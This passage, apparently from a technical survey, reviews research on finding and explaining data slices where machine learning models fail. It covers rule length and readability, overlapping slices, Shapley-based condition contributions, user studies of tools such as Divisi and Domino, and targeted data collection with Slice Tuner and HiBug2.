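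Participants also rated the more complex sets as harder to use. None of the additions significantly affected accuracy, which Lage and colleagues attributed to telling people to put accuracy before speed, so that extra difficulty showed up as extra time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had also found that longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but hardly less accurate.

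A developer can easily spare two seconds to read a more exact rule, but the experiment doesn't quite show that an extra condition would add only two seconds. Lage and colleagues lengthened the recommendations, not the conditions that lead to them, because people could scan the conditions quickly for the facts they needed. For slices, the rule length that matters is the number of conditions. The results also come from a select group of 367 of the 900 participants. Most of the others were excluded because they had failed the practice questions.

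Inventing a feature to stand for a recurring combination of conditions can slow readers down. In half the rule sets with recurring combinations, the researchers gave each combination a name and used it in the rules, much as a developer might define "new freelancer" to mean "self-employed AND moved in the past year". They expected the names to help, but people were about 13 seconds slower in the medical version and eight seconds slower in the food version, presumably because they had to look up what each name meant. The researchers suggest testing whether familiar names would work better. Until someone does, replacing two plain conditions with one unfamiliar name is a doubtful way to shorten a rule.

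Other studies did find an effect on accuracy. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, larger models led to more wrong answers, slower answers and less confidence, though the link was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models stop being useful in practice beyond a certain complexity. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) also found that people had more difficulty with more complex decision trees.

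How rules are combined can also matter. Lage and colleagues cite a finding by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that people describe a model faster and more accurately from independent rules than from a chain of "if", "else if" and "else". In a chain, each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader has to remember those too. Lists of slices have the advantage of being independent rules. The rules from Slice Finder's tree are closer to a chain, since each one repeats conditions such as "not married" from the splits above it.

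Two newer studies suggest that length may matter less than whether the reader has the rule at hand. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people tried to predict a model's answers, sometimes with an explanation in view and sometimes without. On questions about mushrooms, people given rules were right 78.7% of the time with the rules in view and 63.9% without them. For wine quality, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. They could evidently use the rules while looking at them but didn't remember them well. Others were given weights, which show how much each feature counts, and did about equally well with and without them. On the wine questions without an explanation, the weights group was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the rules group. The complexity of the explanations had no significant effect.

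The other study, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), compared rules, pictures and plain language as explanations of a program that looks for the best settings for a task. As its title indicates, having an explanation mattered regardless of its format.

There is still little evidence on the effects of rule length. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists five common measures of complexity, including the number of rules, the maximum rule length and the overlap between rules, and notes that nobody has fully investigated how these measures affect understanding.

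### When people prefer longer rules

How quickly people understand a rule doesn't determine whether they prefer it. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of examples. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its odor, while the long one used its gill size, stalk, ring and spore color. People picked the rule they found more plausible and rated how strongly they preferred it. The correlations in the table run from −1 to 1, and a positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

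| Topic | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Deaths in traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Movie ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | Not reported |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and had no clear preference on the other two topics. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs, so it may have more to do with those particular rules than with length.

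Some of the preference for longer rules came from a misunderstanding. People may read "married AND aged 45 to 65" as including everyone in either group, just as "He invited friends and colleagues" can include friends who aren't colleagues. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with new participants, who first had to pass a test that included rules with contradictory conditions. The failure rate on the entry test rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms.

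Colleagues without a technical background may misread the AND in a slice rule as a union and think that each extra condition makes the slice bigger. Full statements, such as "the person is married, and the same person is between 45 and 65", make this mistake less likely.

A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes the combination feel more likely because it fits Linda's description. A detailed slice rule might seem more convincing for the same reason.

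The figures shown beside a rule can also mislead people. In a third experiment, participants saw how many movies each rule covered and how often it was right. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52% of 995 movies and the longer rule for 53% of 55 movies. Participants tended to favor the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), and the number of movies made no detectable difference. If developers read slice reports in the same way, they will favor small slices with high error rates, whose rank is most likely to be due to chance. Printing the size next to the error rate may not be enough to prevent this. Showing a range of plausible error rates might work better, because the range is visibly wider for a small slice.

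In his 2017 doctoral thesis, Kliegr, one of the three researchers, concluded that more concise rules would reduce many of these biases. That fits the finding that longer rules appeal to people more than they should, but people who know the subject sometimes have good reasons to want more detail. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand for labor agreements, which they probably knew something about, and harder for contact lenses, which they probably didn't. In another study, by Kononenko, doctors rejected decision tree rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute.

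A rule can distinguish a group from others without describing it well. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but it gives little idea of what elephants are like. "Large, heavy and gray, with big ears, tusks and a trunk" picks out the same animals and describes them much better. In a mushroom example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, the rule "odor is foul" covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A rule with five conditions on the veil, gills, bruises, ring and stalk covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The longer rule is no more exact, but it describes the mushrooms in much more detail.

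Extra conditions like these don't shrink the slice, so they avoid the usual drawback of longer rules. A program could search for a short rule and then list what else the people in the slice have in common. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that medical experts found rules more plausible when researchers added such "supporting factors". For example, most of the 400 people who meet both A and B might have several employers, which would suggest irregular income. The list gives the developer more to think about, but even a plausible list only provides guesses.

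### Setting the balance

Programs control rule length in several ways, the simplest of which is a hard cap. A cap of one condition gives "A" and "B" as separate rules for both lending models, which is wrong for the first, while a cap of two allows the conditions to be combined. A cap is easy to understand and limits the search, but it permits conditions up to the limit without penalty and excludes any beyond it, regardless of how much each would add.

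A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a slice's score for each condition. If SliceLine's score had a penalty of 0.2 per condition, it would give the right answer for both models. For the first model, the pair would still outscore A, by 4.44 to 0.61. For the second, the scores before the penalty are almost equal, at 0.812 for the pair and 0.806 for A, so the penalty would put A and B first, ahead of the pair.

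The penalty also removes conditions that help only by luck. In the example with ten meaningless conditions, adding any one of them to the pair would leave 40 of its 400 people out of the slice. If the model happened to be right on slightly more than half of those 40, the error rate among the remaining 360 would rise, and the three-condition rule could score higher than the pair. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the chance that at least one of the ten produces a higher-scoring rule from about 70% to about 2%.

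The size of the penalty is hard to choose. A penalty of 0.2 is small compared with SliceLine's scores but large compared with an effect size, and the reading experiments give no way to convert seconds into either. Chung and colleagues' objection to weighing size against loss also applies here. Slice Finder avoids the choice by always ranking slices with fewer conditions first, which amounts to an unlimited penalty on extra conditions among the slices that qualify.

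In *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification*, Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2016) let the user state in advance roughly how many rules there should be and how long, and the program departs from this only as far as the data justifies. Their method builds a predictive model, but a slice search could borrow the idea. For penalties on whole sets of rules, Lage and colleagues conclude from their timings that designers should worry less about repeated features and more about length and new concepts.

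Description length provides a penalty that nobody has to choose. The idea is to send someone a list of which predictions were wrong, using as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. A rule that separates cases with many errors from cases with few makes the list shorter, but the sender must also spend bits on the rule:

description length = bits to state the rule + bits to list the errors, given the rule

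If a group has n cases and an error rate of p, listing its errors takes about

n × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)) bits

This is one bit per case at an error rate of 50% and 0.29 bits at 5%. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 200 possible conditions, so naming one takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. The table applies this to the first lending model, where C is one of the meaningless conditions.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the errors | Total |
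|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,584.2 | 3,584.2 |
| A | 7.6 | 3,459.7 | 3,467.3 |
| A AND B | 14.3 | 3,149.4 | 3,163.7 |
| A AND B AND C | 20.3 | 3,196.8 | 3,217.1 |

The pair gives the shortest total. Condition B costs about seven bits and saves 310, while C costs six and saves nothing. (Real systems use more elaborate codes, which also charge for stating the error rates.)

Unlike a cap, the criterion adjusts to the amount of data. Stating a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the number it saves grows with the number of cases. In this example, "A AND B" saves about 0.043 bits per case, so it saves more bits than it takes to state only if the dataset has more than about 330 cases, 13 of them in the slice. With fewer cases, the program would report nothing. Yang and colleagues point out that the method in *Robust subgroup discovery* penalizes small subgroups with a description-length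 term, although they object to it, as they do to any single score.

The number of bits in a description also doesn't measure how easy people find it. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote a joke about directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. These directions might be the most compact possible, but hardly anyone could follow them.

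## Overlapping slices and the contribution of each condition

Slices in a list can overlap even when the rule length is well chosen. The sizes of Slice Finder's first three census slices, "married", "husband" and "wife", add up to 27,934, but if every husband and wife is also in the married slice, the list covers only 14,065 different people. Chung and colleagues find it interesting that the model fails for husbands and wives but not for people in other family relationships. This is probably the same weakness that appears in the married slice.

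### Why ranked lists repeat themselves

Slice-finding programs usually score each slice separately, so if one slice scores well, any other rule that picks out nearly the same people will also score well and appear close to it on the list. Some tables have two columns that divide the rows identically, like the census columns that record education in words and in code. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) handles this by grouping descriptions that cover exactly the same rows. The paper is about trends that reverse when an analyst splits the data, but the same grouping would work for slices.

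Most repeated slices aren't exact copies, and they can crowd out other findings during the search. *Diverse subgroup set discovery* (van Leeuwen and Knobbe, 2012) gives the example of a search through car accidents. The four best one-condition rules are "fatalities at least 1", "nature = fatal", "fatalities at least 2" and "nature ≠ damage only", and "time = night" comes fifth. A beam search that keeps only four rules drops "time = night" and builds all its longer rules from variations on deadly accidents. In one of the paper's experiments on real data, the top 100 groups covered almost exactly the same rows.

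Stopping a search early can also turn one problem into several findings. In an artificial dataset from Pastor and colleagues, the errors are exactly described by two rules of three conditions, one where three yes-or-no features are all "yes" and one where they are all "no". With its default effect-size threshold, Slice Finder returned six rules of two conditions, such as "first = yes AND second = yes", because each already met the threshold. It found the two exact rules only when Pastor and colleagues raised the threshold to 1.65.

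### What a whole list covers

Adding up the error coverage of each slice counts some errors more than once. The coverage of a whole list is

error coverage of list = errors in at least one of its slices / errors in whole dataset

If the classifier in the artificial example was right everywhere else, each of the six short rules contains half of all the errors. Their individual coverages add up to 300%, but together they cover 100% of the errors. Even the 100% figure is uninformative because the six slices together contain every row in the dataset, since any three yes-or-no answers include at least two that match. The two exact rules also cover all the errors but contain only a quarter of the rows. A developer should therefore compare a list's error coverage with its combined size, just as for a single slice.

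Chung and colleagues pooled slices this way in their test with planted weaknesses, so a search could return the same planted group under five different descriptions without lowering its score.

### Whether every condition is needed

Divisi can rank slices by how much the full rule improves on its shorter versions. Sivaraman and colleagues call this score the interaction effect:

interaction ratio = error rate in slice / highest error rate among its shorter rules and the whole dataset

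The rate can be for any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether both responses to a prompt were unsafe. That rate was 84% for prompts with words from both the "enforcement, personnel" and "law, laws" clusters. It was 80% without the "law, laws" condition and 52% without the "enforcement, personnel" condition. The rate with both conditions is 1.05 times the rate with "enforcement, personnel" alone (84/80), so "law, laws" adds little. The rule with only "enforcement, personnel" also covers at least as many prompts as the rule with both conditions.

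The highest possible ratio depends on the original rule's rate. Since no rate can exceed 100%, extending a rule with a rate of 80% can't give a ratio above 1.25. In the first lending model, where self-employed people who had recently moved had an error rate of 50%, the ratio is 50/14, or 3.6.

The name "interaction effect" is slightly misleading, because the ratio can be above 1 even when neither condition changes the effect of the other. In the second lending model, self-employment and a recent move each added nine percentage points to the error rate, whether or not the other condition held, yet the ratio is 21.2/14, or 1.5. For a rule with three or more conditions, the developer can tell from a ratio near 1 that at least one condition could be dropped, but not which one.

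### Dividing the divergence among the conditions

DivExplorer uses Shapley values to measure how much each condition in a rule contributes to the slice's divergence, the gap between its error rate and the overall rate. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. DivExplorer calculates how much the divergence changes when it adds a condition to the rule. Because this change depends on which conditions are already there, it averages the change over every possible order of adding them.

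Suppose both responses were unsafe for 45% of all prompts. The two conditions in the prompt rule then have these contributions, in percentage points:

| Order | "Enforcement, personnel" adds | "Law, laws" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Enforcement, personnel" first | 80 − 45 = 35 | 84 − 80 = 4 |
| "Law, laws" first | 84 − 52 = 32 | 52 − 45 = 7 |
| Average | 33.5 | 5.5 |

The averages add up to 39 points, which is the slice's full divergence (84 − 45). This is always true of Shapley values.

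A rule with n conditions has n! orders, but the program doesn't have to go through them one by one. To find the contribution of a condition c, it takes every shorter rule made from the other conditions, including the empty rule, and measures the change from adding c. If the shorter rule has j conditions, that change gets a weight of

j! × (n − j − 1)! / n!

With three conditions, the weights are 1/3 for the empty rule, 1/6 for each of the two one-condition rules and 1/3 for the two-condition rule. DivExplorer's complete search has already measured all these rules.

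In the COMPAS slice of men under 25 with more than three prior offenses, Pastor and colleagues found that age and prior offenses contributed about equally to the false positive divergence, while being male contributed little. Removing the condition "male" lowers the divergence only from 59 points to 53.

A condition's global divergence is its average effect over all the rules it could join. In the census data, "education = Masters" has the highest false positive divergence of any single condition, but its global divergence is much lower because it raises the rate by itself but adds little to longer rules. In COMPAS, race counts for more when measured globally. Being African American adds almost as much to the false positive rate by this measure as having more than three prior offenses.

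Shapley values are hard to interpret when conditions overlap. Suppose "married" and "husband" covered exactly the same people, with a divergence of 20 points. In a rule containing both, each condition would get 10 points and look half as important as it does alone. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the shorter rules as well.

### Conditions that lower the error rate

A condition can also have a negative contribution. COMPAS wrongly flagged 15.0% of African American men who didn't reoffend, compared with 8.8% of all defendants who didn't. Among these men, the rate was 9.7% for those with no prior offenses and 26.7% for those with more than three. Adding "no prior offenses" therefore removes most of the excess. A developer who saw only the 15.0% would miss this difference.

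Pastor and colleagues call a condition, such as "no prior offenses", corrective if it brings a slice's rate closer to the overall rate, whether from above or below. Among African American men charged with a felony, COMPAS's rate of missed reoffenders was 12.3 points below the overall rate. Adding "one to three prior offenses" shrinks that difference to 1.1 points, so the condition counts as corrective even though it raises the rate of missed reoffenders by about 11 points.

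### Dropping near-duplicates

DivExplorer can shorten its list by dropping any rule that has a condition whose deletion would change the divergence by no more than a set amount. With a limit of five points, this cut the census list for false positives from 4,534 rules to 40. The top three remaining rules were "married AND professional", "professional AND husband" and "bachelor's degree AND married". The first two probably cover mostly the same people, but the program keeps both because it compares each rule only with shorter versions of itself.

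This pruning can also hide a weakness that builds up gradually. If three conditions each add four points, the slice that meets all three is 12 points worse than average. But no single condition adds more than the limit of five points, so the program drops this rule and all its shorter versions.

Comparing the people in each slice would catch more repeats. One measure is the number of people two slices share, divided by the number in either. If all the husbands and wives are in the married slice, this gives 89% for "married" and "husband" but only 10% for "married" and "wife". A cutoff of 80% would remove the "husband" slice but keep the "wife" slice. Using the share of the smaller slice that is also in the larger one would remove both. But it would also remove "self-employed AND recently moved" from the lender's list, because everyone in that slice is also in "self-employed", and the developer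 would no longer see the 50% error rate.

Even an exact duplicate of a slice can be worth keeping if its name is more informative, as "user_age_group = null" would have been in the MLCube example. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) describes a way to search for alternative rules that cover similar examples but use different features. A program could list these rules together as one finding with several names.

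### Choosing a diverse set

Another approach is to choose slices one at a time, giving less credit for errors that earlier choices already cover. Sequential covering removes all the examples in the chosen slice before looking for the next one. Weighted covering keeps them but reduces their weight. In *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery*, each target example, which here would be an error, has a counter that goes up whenever the program selects a rule covering it. Van Leeuwen and Knobbe give two formulas for the weight of an example that i chosen slices already cover:

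additive weight = 1 / (i + 1)

multiplicative weight = γ^i, with γ between 0 and 1

Suppose "married" contains 800 errors and a program has chosen it first. "Husband" contains 700 errors, all of them also in "married". "Works long hours" contains 500, of which 200 are in "married". If the program simply ranks slices by their weighted number of errors, the next choice depends on the method:

| Method | "Husband" | "Works long hours" | Next choice |
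|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 700 | 500 | Husband |
| Multiplicative, γ = 0.9 | 630 | 480 | Husband |
| Additive | 350 | 400 | Works long hours |
| Sequential | 0 | 300 | Works long hours |

Choosing "husband" leaves the list's total at 800 errors, while choosing "works long hours" raises it to 1,100.

Sequential covering can hide failures that occur where slices overlap. In the first lending model, choosing "self-employed" removes everyone who is both self-employed and recently moved. The remaining recent movers have an error rate of only 5%, so "recently moved" looks harmless and the developer has no reason to combine the two conditions. Weighted covering reduces this risk, but the developer has to decide how quickly the weights should fall.

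None of these methods can recover a rule that the search has already dropped, such as "time = night" in the accident example. Van Leeuwen and Knobbe therefore also select for diversity during the beam search, and found this helped most on more complex tasks.

### Drawing the overlap

Divisi shows overlap on a map and leaves the choice to the user. The map places similar examples near each other and merges nearby examples with identical properties into bubbles. Filled bubbles represent errors, and colored borders show which of the selected slices each bubble belongs to. Sivaraman and colleagues tried Venn diagrams in early designs, but data scientists preferred a map of the whole dataset.

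The overlap between two slices can itself be a finding. The map showed that many of the prompts asking for people's addresses also contained "try" or "trying". Over 38% of the prompts meeting both conditions had one safe and one unsafe response, compared with 29% of all the address prompts. A program that treated the overlap as redundant could have missed this higher rate.

Two slices can look closer together or farther apart on the map than they really are, because flattening many features into two dimensions distorts some distances, and Divisi then moves the bubbles slightly so they don't cover each other. A panel beside the map gives the size and outcome rate of each combination of slices, which is a safer basis for deciding whether two findings are the same.

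### Contribution is not cause

A condition can appear to contribute to errors it has nothing to do with. Suppose the census model is wrong on 20% of people whose age and education make their income hard to predict, and on 4% of everyone else. Both rates are the same for married and unmarried people. Half the people are married, and incomes are hard to predict for 60% of married people and 20% of unmarried people.

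| Rule | Error rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.4% | 0 |
| Married | 13.6% | 3.2 points |
| Hard to predict | 20% | 9.6 points |
| Married AND hard to predict | 20% | 9.6 points |

Marriage makes no difference once we know whether someone's income is hard to predict. Yet its Shapley value in the two-condition rule is 1.6 points, the average of 3.2 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. The interaction ratio does better here, since 20/20 is exactly 1. But if the table had no column for income predictability, "married" would be the only available rule, and both measures would attribute the whole gap to it.

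The same caution applies to sensitive features. In data on American law students, Pastor and colleagues looked at Black men with low entrance exam scores, whose first-year grades were far below average. Of the conditions defining this group, race had by far the largest Shapley value. They reasonably call this a warning signal that merits further investigation, because race could be a proxy for something the table doesn't record.

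A developer could check for such stand-ins by comparing people with the same features, but Pfohl and colleagues show that this isn't always the right comparison. If the groups differ only in how common high incomes are, the developer should instead compare people with the same true label. Among people with the same label, any model that doesn't use group membership as an input should do equally well on both groups. If the data is a skewed sample, either comparison can mislead unless the developer knows how the skew arose.

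Xu and Vreeken give the conditions for reading a difference between two groups within a slice as an effect of group membership. Without random assignment to the groups, the table must record every common cause of membership and the outcome, and the outcome must not vary with the other features within the slice. Both groups must also occur at every combination of features. "Married" and "husband" fail this last requirement because there are practically no unmarried husbands to compare with married ones.

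Repairing one slice can give some evidence about whether overlapping slices share a cause. Chen and colleagues, who built HiBug2, retrained an image classifier on 20 new images matching one weak slice. Accuracy also improved on weak slices that shared a tag with it, such as the same object color, and fell slightly on those that shared no tags with it. They suggest that the overlapping slices may reflect a common weakness. But images that share a tag may also look alike in other ways, so training on one slice could help with the others even if the tag had nothing to do with the original errors.

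## How people use slices to diagnose and repair models

Retraining on new images is one of several ways to act on a weak slice. Before choosing a remedy, a developer has to work out which examples the model fails on and, for some remedies, why it fails.

### Data scientists at work with Divisi

Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists think aloud while using Divisi for about an hour each. The participants analyzed a survey of 129,880 airline passengers with 22 features, including fare class, flight distance and Wi-Fi ratings. In one task, they looked for the kinds of passengers who tended to be dissatisfied. Overall, 57% of passengers were. In the other, they looked for the kinds whose satisfaction was often predicted wrongly by a model with an overall error rate of 4.8%. In both tasks, they had to prepare findings for the airline.

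Nine of the 13 participants had analyzed subgroups before, but none had used a program made for it. Some wrote their own filters, so they checked only the features they already had in mind. Divisi's list of rules surprised several of them. Four had expected flight delays or similar complaints to matter a lot, but delays rarely appeared in the top rules. To check this, one participant wrote a rule for long delays and compared its figures with those of the other rules in the list.

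In the error task, eight participants noticed that the model often failed on passengers outside the loyalty program, and seven noticed that it failed on people who gave several neutral ratings. Many found such patterns by scanning the list for recurring conditions rather than studying one rule closely. Three concluded that the model had trouble with passengers who liked some parts of the flight and disliked others. No single conjunction describes that group, because a rule such as "Wi-Fi = satisfied AND boarding = not satisfied" covers only one of many possible mixtures. A person has to read several rules and generalize.

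Participants weighed the scores differently. Eleven ranked slices by their rate of errors or dissatisfaction, seven also weighted coverage, and six adjusted the preference for simple rules. One wanted rules with more than one condition but not too many, covering about 10% of passengers, with as high an error rate as possible. Participants valued short rules partly because they helped them get to know the data and partly because they had to explain the results to someone else. Three experts the researchers interviewed before building Divisi also valued clear rules for talking to less technical colleagues. The experiments on reading rules didn't test this use, in which the analyst understands the rule but worries that the audience will lose patience.

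Longer rules helped participants test ideas. Six changed or removed conditions to see how features worked together. One switched a rule between economy and business class and concluded that in-flight service mattered less to economy passengers. Four added conditions to a rule from the list, one of them hoping to find something the airline could act on. Four complained about rules containing "neutral" ratings, which gave the airline nothing obvious to fix.

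Five participants wondered whether a condition in a rule had appeared by chance or through a correlation with something else. Divisi's separate evaluation data helps identify conditions that appeared by chance, but it can't show which of two correlated features matters. One participant found a very dissatisfied group whose rule included being satisfied with departure and arrival times, and wanted to know what else those passengers disliked.

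The study had no control group, and the researchers didn't check whether the participants' conclusions were right. The researchers also supplied the data, so participants lacked the background knowledge that a developer has about a familiar model. The study is good evidence of what people want from rules, but it doesn't measure how well people diagnose failures.

### How often people identify the right group

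Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured whether people reached correct conclusions. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and looked at airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each examined 12 groups of photographs. Four groups came from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, another clustering program, and four were random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object. The students didn't know which source each group came from.

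For each group, a student saw 20 photographs, with the model's misses marked, and described the kind of photograph the model seemed to fail on, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then searched the test data for photographs that matched the description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

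| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The 136 descriptions came from 15 people looking at 60 groups, so they aren't independent, and they are weaker evidence than 136 independent descriptions would be. Still, Domino seems to have helped a good deal, although more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups were wrong.

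Students had no reliable way to tell which of their descriptions were right. They found the groups made by Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors, but descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Among those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions based on the two programs. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the programs' groups and different descriptions for 30%.

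Clustering programs search for similar photographs with many errors, so they can return a group that looks convincing but is misleading. Suppose a model misses 20% of stop signs, in snow and in clear weather alike. The test data has 200 snowy photographs, so the model misses 40 of those signs. A program might return 20 snowy photographs that include 18 of the misses. A developer who sees a 90% failure rate and snow in every picture will blame the snow, but the model missed only 12% of the signs (22 of 180) in the other snowy photographs. The company might then spend money collecting photographs in snowy regions, or delay selling its cars there, even though the model does no worse in snow.

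An exact rule prevents this mistake. The slice "weather = snow" contains all 200 photographs, including those the model got right, so its error rate is 20% and it doesn't stand out. This protection depends on correct tags and is lost when the developer generalizes beyond the rule, as Chung and colleagues did from two exact amounts of capital gain.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that programs should let people test a description immediately and should show them counterexamples, such as snowy photographs in which the model found the sign. Several students asked for something similar. The disagreement between students could also be useful if a team tested each description as a separate guess.

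### Descriptions written by language models

Some newer programs have a language model do part of the interpreting. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a design for object detectors in which the program writes sentences explaining each slice and its likely root cause. Experts can correct these sentences, or type their own description and see the detector's results on matching images. Typing a description would let them test a guess about snow before acting on it. The written explanations carry a risk, because a developer may be less skeptical of a fluent sentence about a cause than of 20 photographs.

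There is little evidence so far on whether such descriptions lead people to better conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model, not people, judge GH-ESD's descriptions. Yang and colleagues' study of how SemSlicer helps practitioners had one participant. Neither study compared people using generated descriptions with people working without them, whereas Johnson and colleagues did make that comparison for clusters.

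Repantis and colleagues regard descriptions from such programs as candidates for an audit, provided the developer tests them on examples that were not used to propose them.

### Repairs that depend on the cause

Some repairs require a diagnosis. In the MLCube example, Jane could recode the age column only after discovering that zero meant "missing". Correcting wrong labels or adding a missing column also requires the developer to know what is wrong with the data.

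Reweighting seems to be a less demanding repair. The developer gives errors on the weak slice more weight during training, which improves accuracy there but reduces it somewhat elsewhere. This can work if the table contains the information the model needs but the slice was too small to influence training. If that information is missing, reweighting can make the model worse.

Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical to a model. Seventy repay their loans, and 30 with irregular incomes don't. The model predicts that everyone will repay, so it is wrong about the 30. Staff have identified these 30 in the training data, but the model has no column for irregular income. If the developer triples their weight, they count as much as 90 people, and the best single prediction for all 100 becomes that nobody will repay. The model is then wrong about the 70 who do repay, but a developer who checked only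 the other 30 would think the repair had worked.

### Collecting more examples

Developers can find out whether more data would help without knowing why a model fails. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, present a program that decides how many new examples to collect for each slice. It relies on learning curves, which show how a model's loss falls as the training data grows. For a slice with n training examples, the program assumes that

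loss = b × n^(−a)

where b and a are positive numbers that differ between slices. A larger a means that the loss falls faster. Suppose one slice has the curve 4 × n^(−0.5) and another has 0.5 × n^(−0.05). With 100 examples each, both have a loss of about 0.40. With 400 each, the first has a loss of 0.20 and the second 0.37. The two slices look equally weak at the start, but new data would be far more useful for the first. The second may have mostly unavoidable error, or the model may be of the wrong type.

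The program works as follows:

1. It trains models on random samples of different sizes and measures each model's loss on every slice.
2. It fits a curve to each slice's losses.
3. It chooses how many examples to collect for each slice within a fixed budget, taking into account that some examples cost more than others.
4. It has the developer collect part of the data, then fits the curves again and revises the plan.

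In the third step, the program minimizes

sum of predicted losses + λ × sum of max(0, predicted loss / average loss − 1)

The second sum penalizes slices whose loss is above the average, and the user sets λ to control the strength of the penalty. On photographs of clothing, raising λ from 0 to 10 increased the overall loss from 0.284 to 0.317 but reduced the average gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss from 0.160 to 0.112.

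Tae and Whang compared the program with collecting the same number of examples for every slice. They used four datasets, whose slices were ten types of clothing; 20 types of clothing and handwritten digits; eight groups of faces by race and sex; and four groups in census data by race and sex. They added 300 examples to the census data and 3,000 to each of the others. "Gap" in the table is the average difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss.

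| Data | Loss before | Loss, equal numbers | Loss, Slice Tuner | Gap before | Gap, equal numbers | Gap, Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Clothing and digits | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| Faces | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Census | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

Much of the improvement in overall loss came from having more data of any kind. Collecting equal numbers of examples for each slice reduced the loss by about half to nine-tenths as much as Slice Tuner did. Targeting made more difference to the gaps between slices, which Slice Tuner reduced at least twice as much as equal collection did. Both methods produced small gains on the face and income datasets.

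Adding training data for one group can make a model perform worse on others. In a separate test on faces, Tae and Whang started with 50 images of white men and 300 of each other group, then added only images of white men. As they added more, the model's loss rose for most other groups but fell for white women, probably because their images were similar to the new ones.

A repair can also make the worst slice worse while the averages improve. When Tae and Whang used the whole budget for clothing and digits in one round, without updating the curves, the overall loss fell from 0.299 to 0.266 and the average gap from 0.198 to 0.181. But the largest gap rose from 0.691 to 1.169, so the loss on the worst slice rose from about 0.99 to 1.44. Collecting the data in stages reduced the largest gap to about 0.40. After a repair, developers should check every slice, not just the one that prompted it.

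Short rules are useful here because other people can follow them. Tae and Whang paid online workers four cents for each new face image from a stated group, such as white women. The workers had to recognize members of the group, but didn't need to know why the model did badly on it. Finding an image of an Indian woman took them about 50% longer than finding one of a Black man, and the program included the extra time in its costs.

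However, a short rule may lead developers to collect data on the wrong people. In the first lending model, errors are concentrated among self-employed people who recently moved, who make up only a fifth of self-employed applicants. Collecting data on 1,000 more self-employed applicants would add about 200 people from that group. Using the longer rule would add five times as many for the same budget, if such people were equally easy to find. Tae and Whang recommend using slices in which any new example is about as helpful as any other, and suggest splitting mixed slices with a decision tree. They also assume that slices don't overlap, so a developer would have to reorganize a typical ranked list before using the program.

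### Choosing new images with HiBug2

Chen and colleagues used HiBug2 to tag an existing pool of images and pick those that matched the slices on which the model did worst. They then retrained each model and tested it on separate images, averaging the results over five runs. They measured accuracy for classification and average precision, which also has a maximum of 100%, for the other two tasks.

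| Task | Images added | Before | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 500 | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| Locating people's joints | 1,240 | 82.2% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Detecting objects | 500 | 65.1% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.3% |

HiBug2 did best on all three tasks. Randomly selected images produced nearly two-thirds of HiBug2's gain in classification but only an eighth in object detection, so the value of targeting appears to depend on the task. HiBug, the earlier version with less consistent tags, also did better than random selection on every task. Descriptions may not need to be very exact to help with choosing data.

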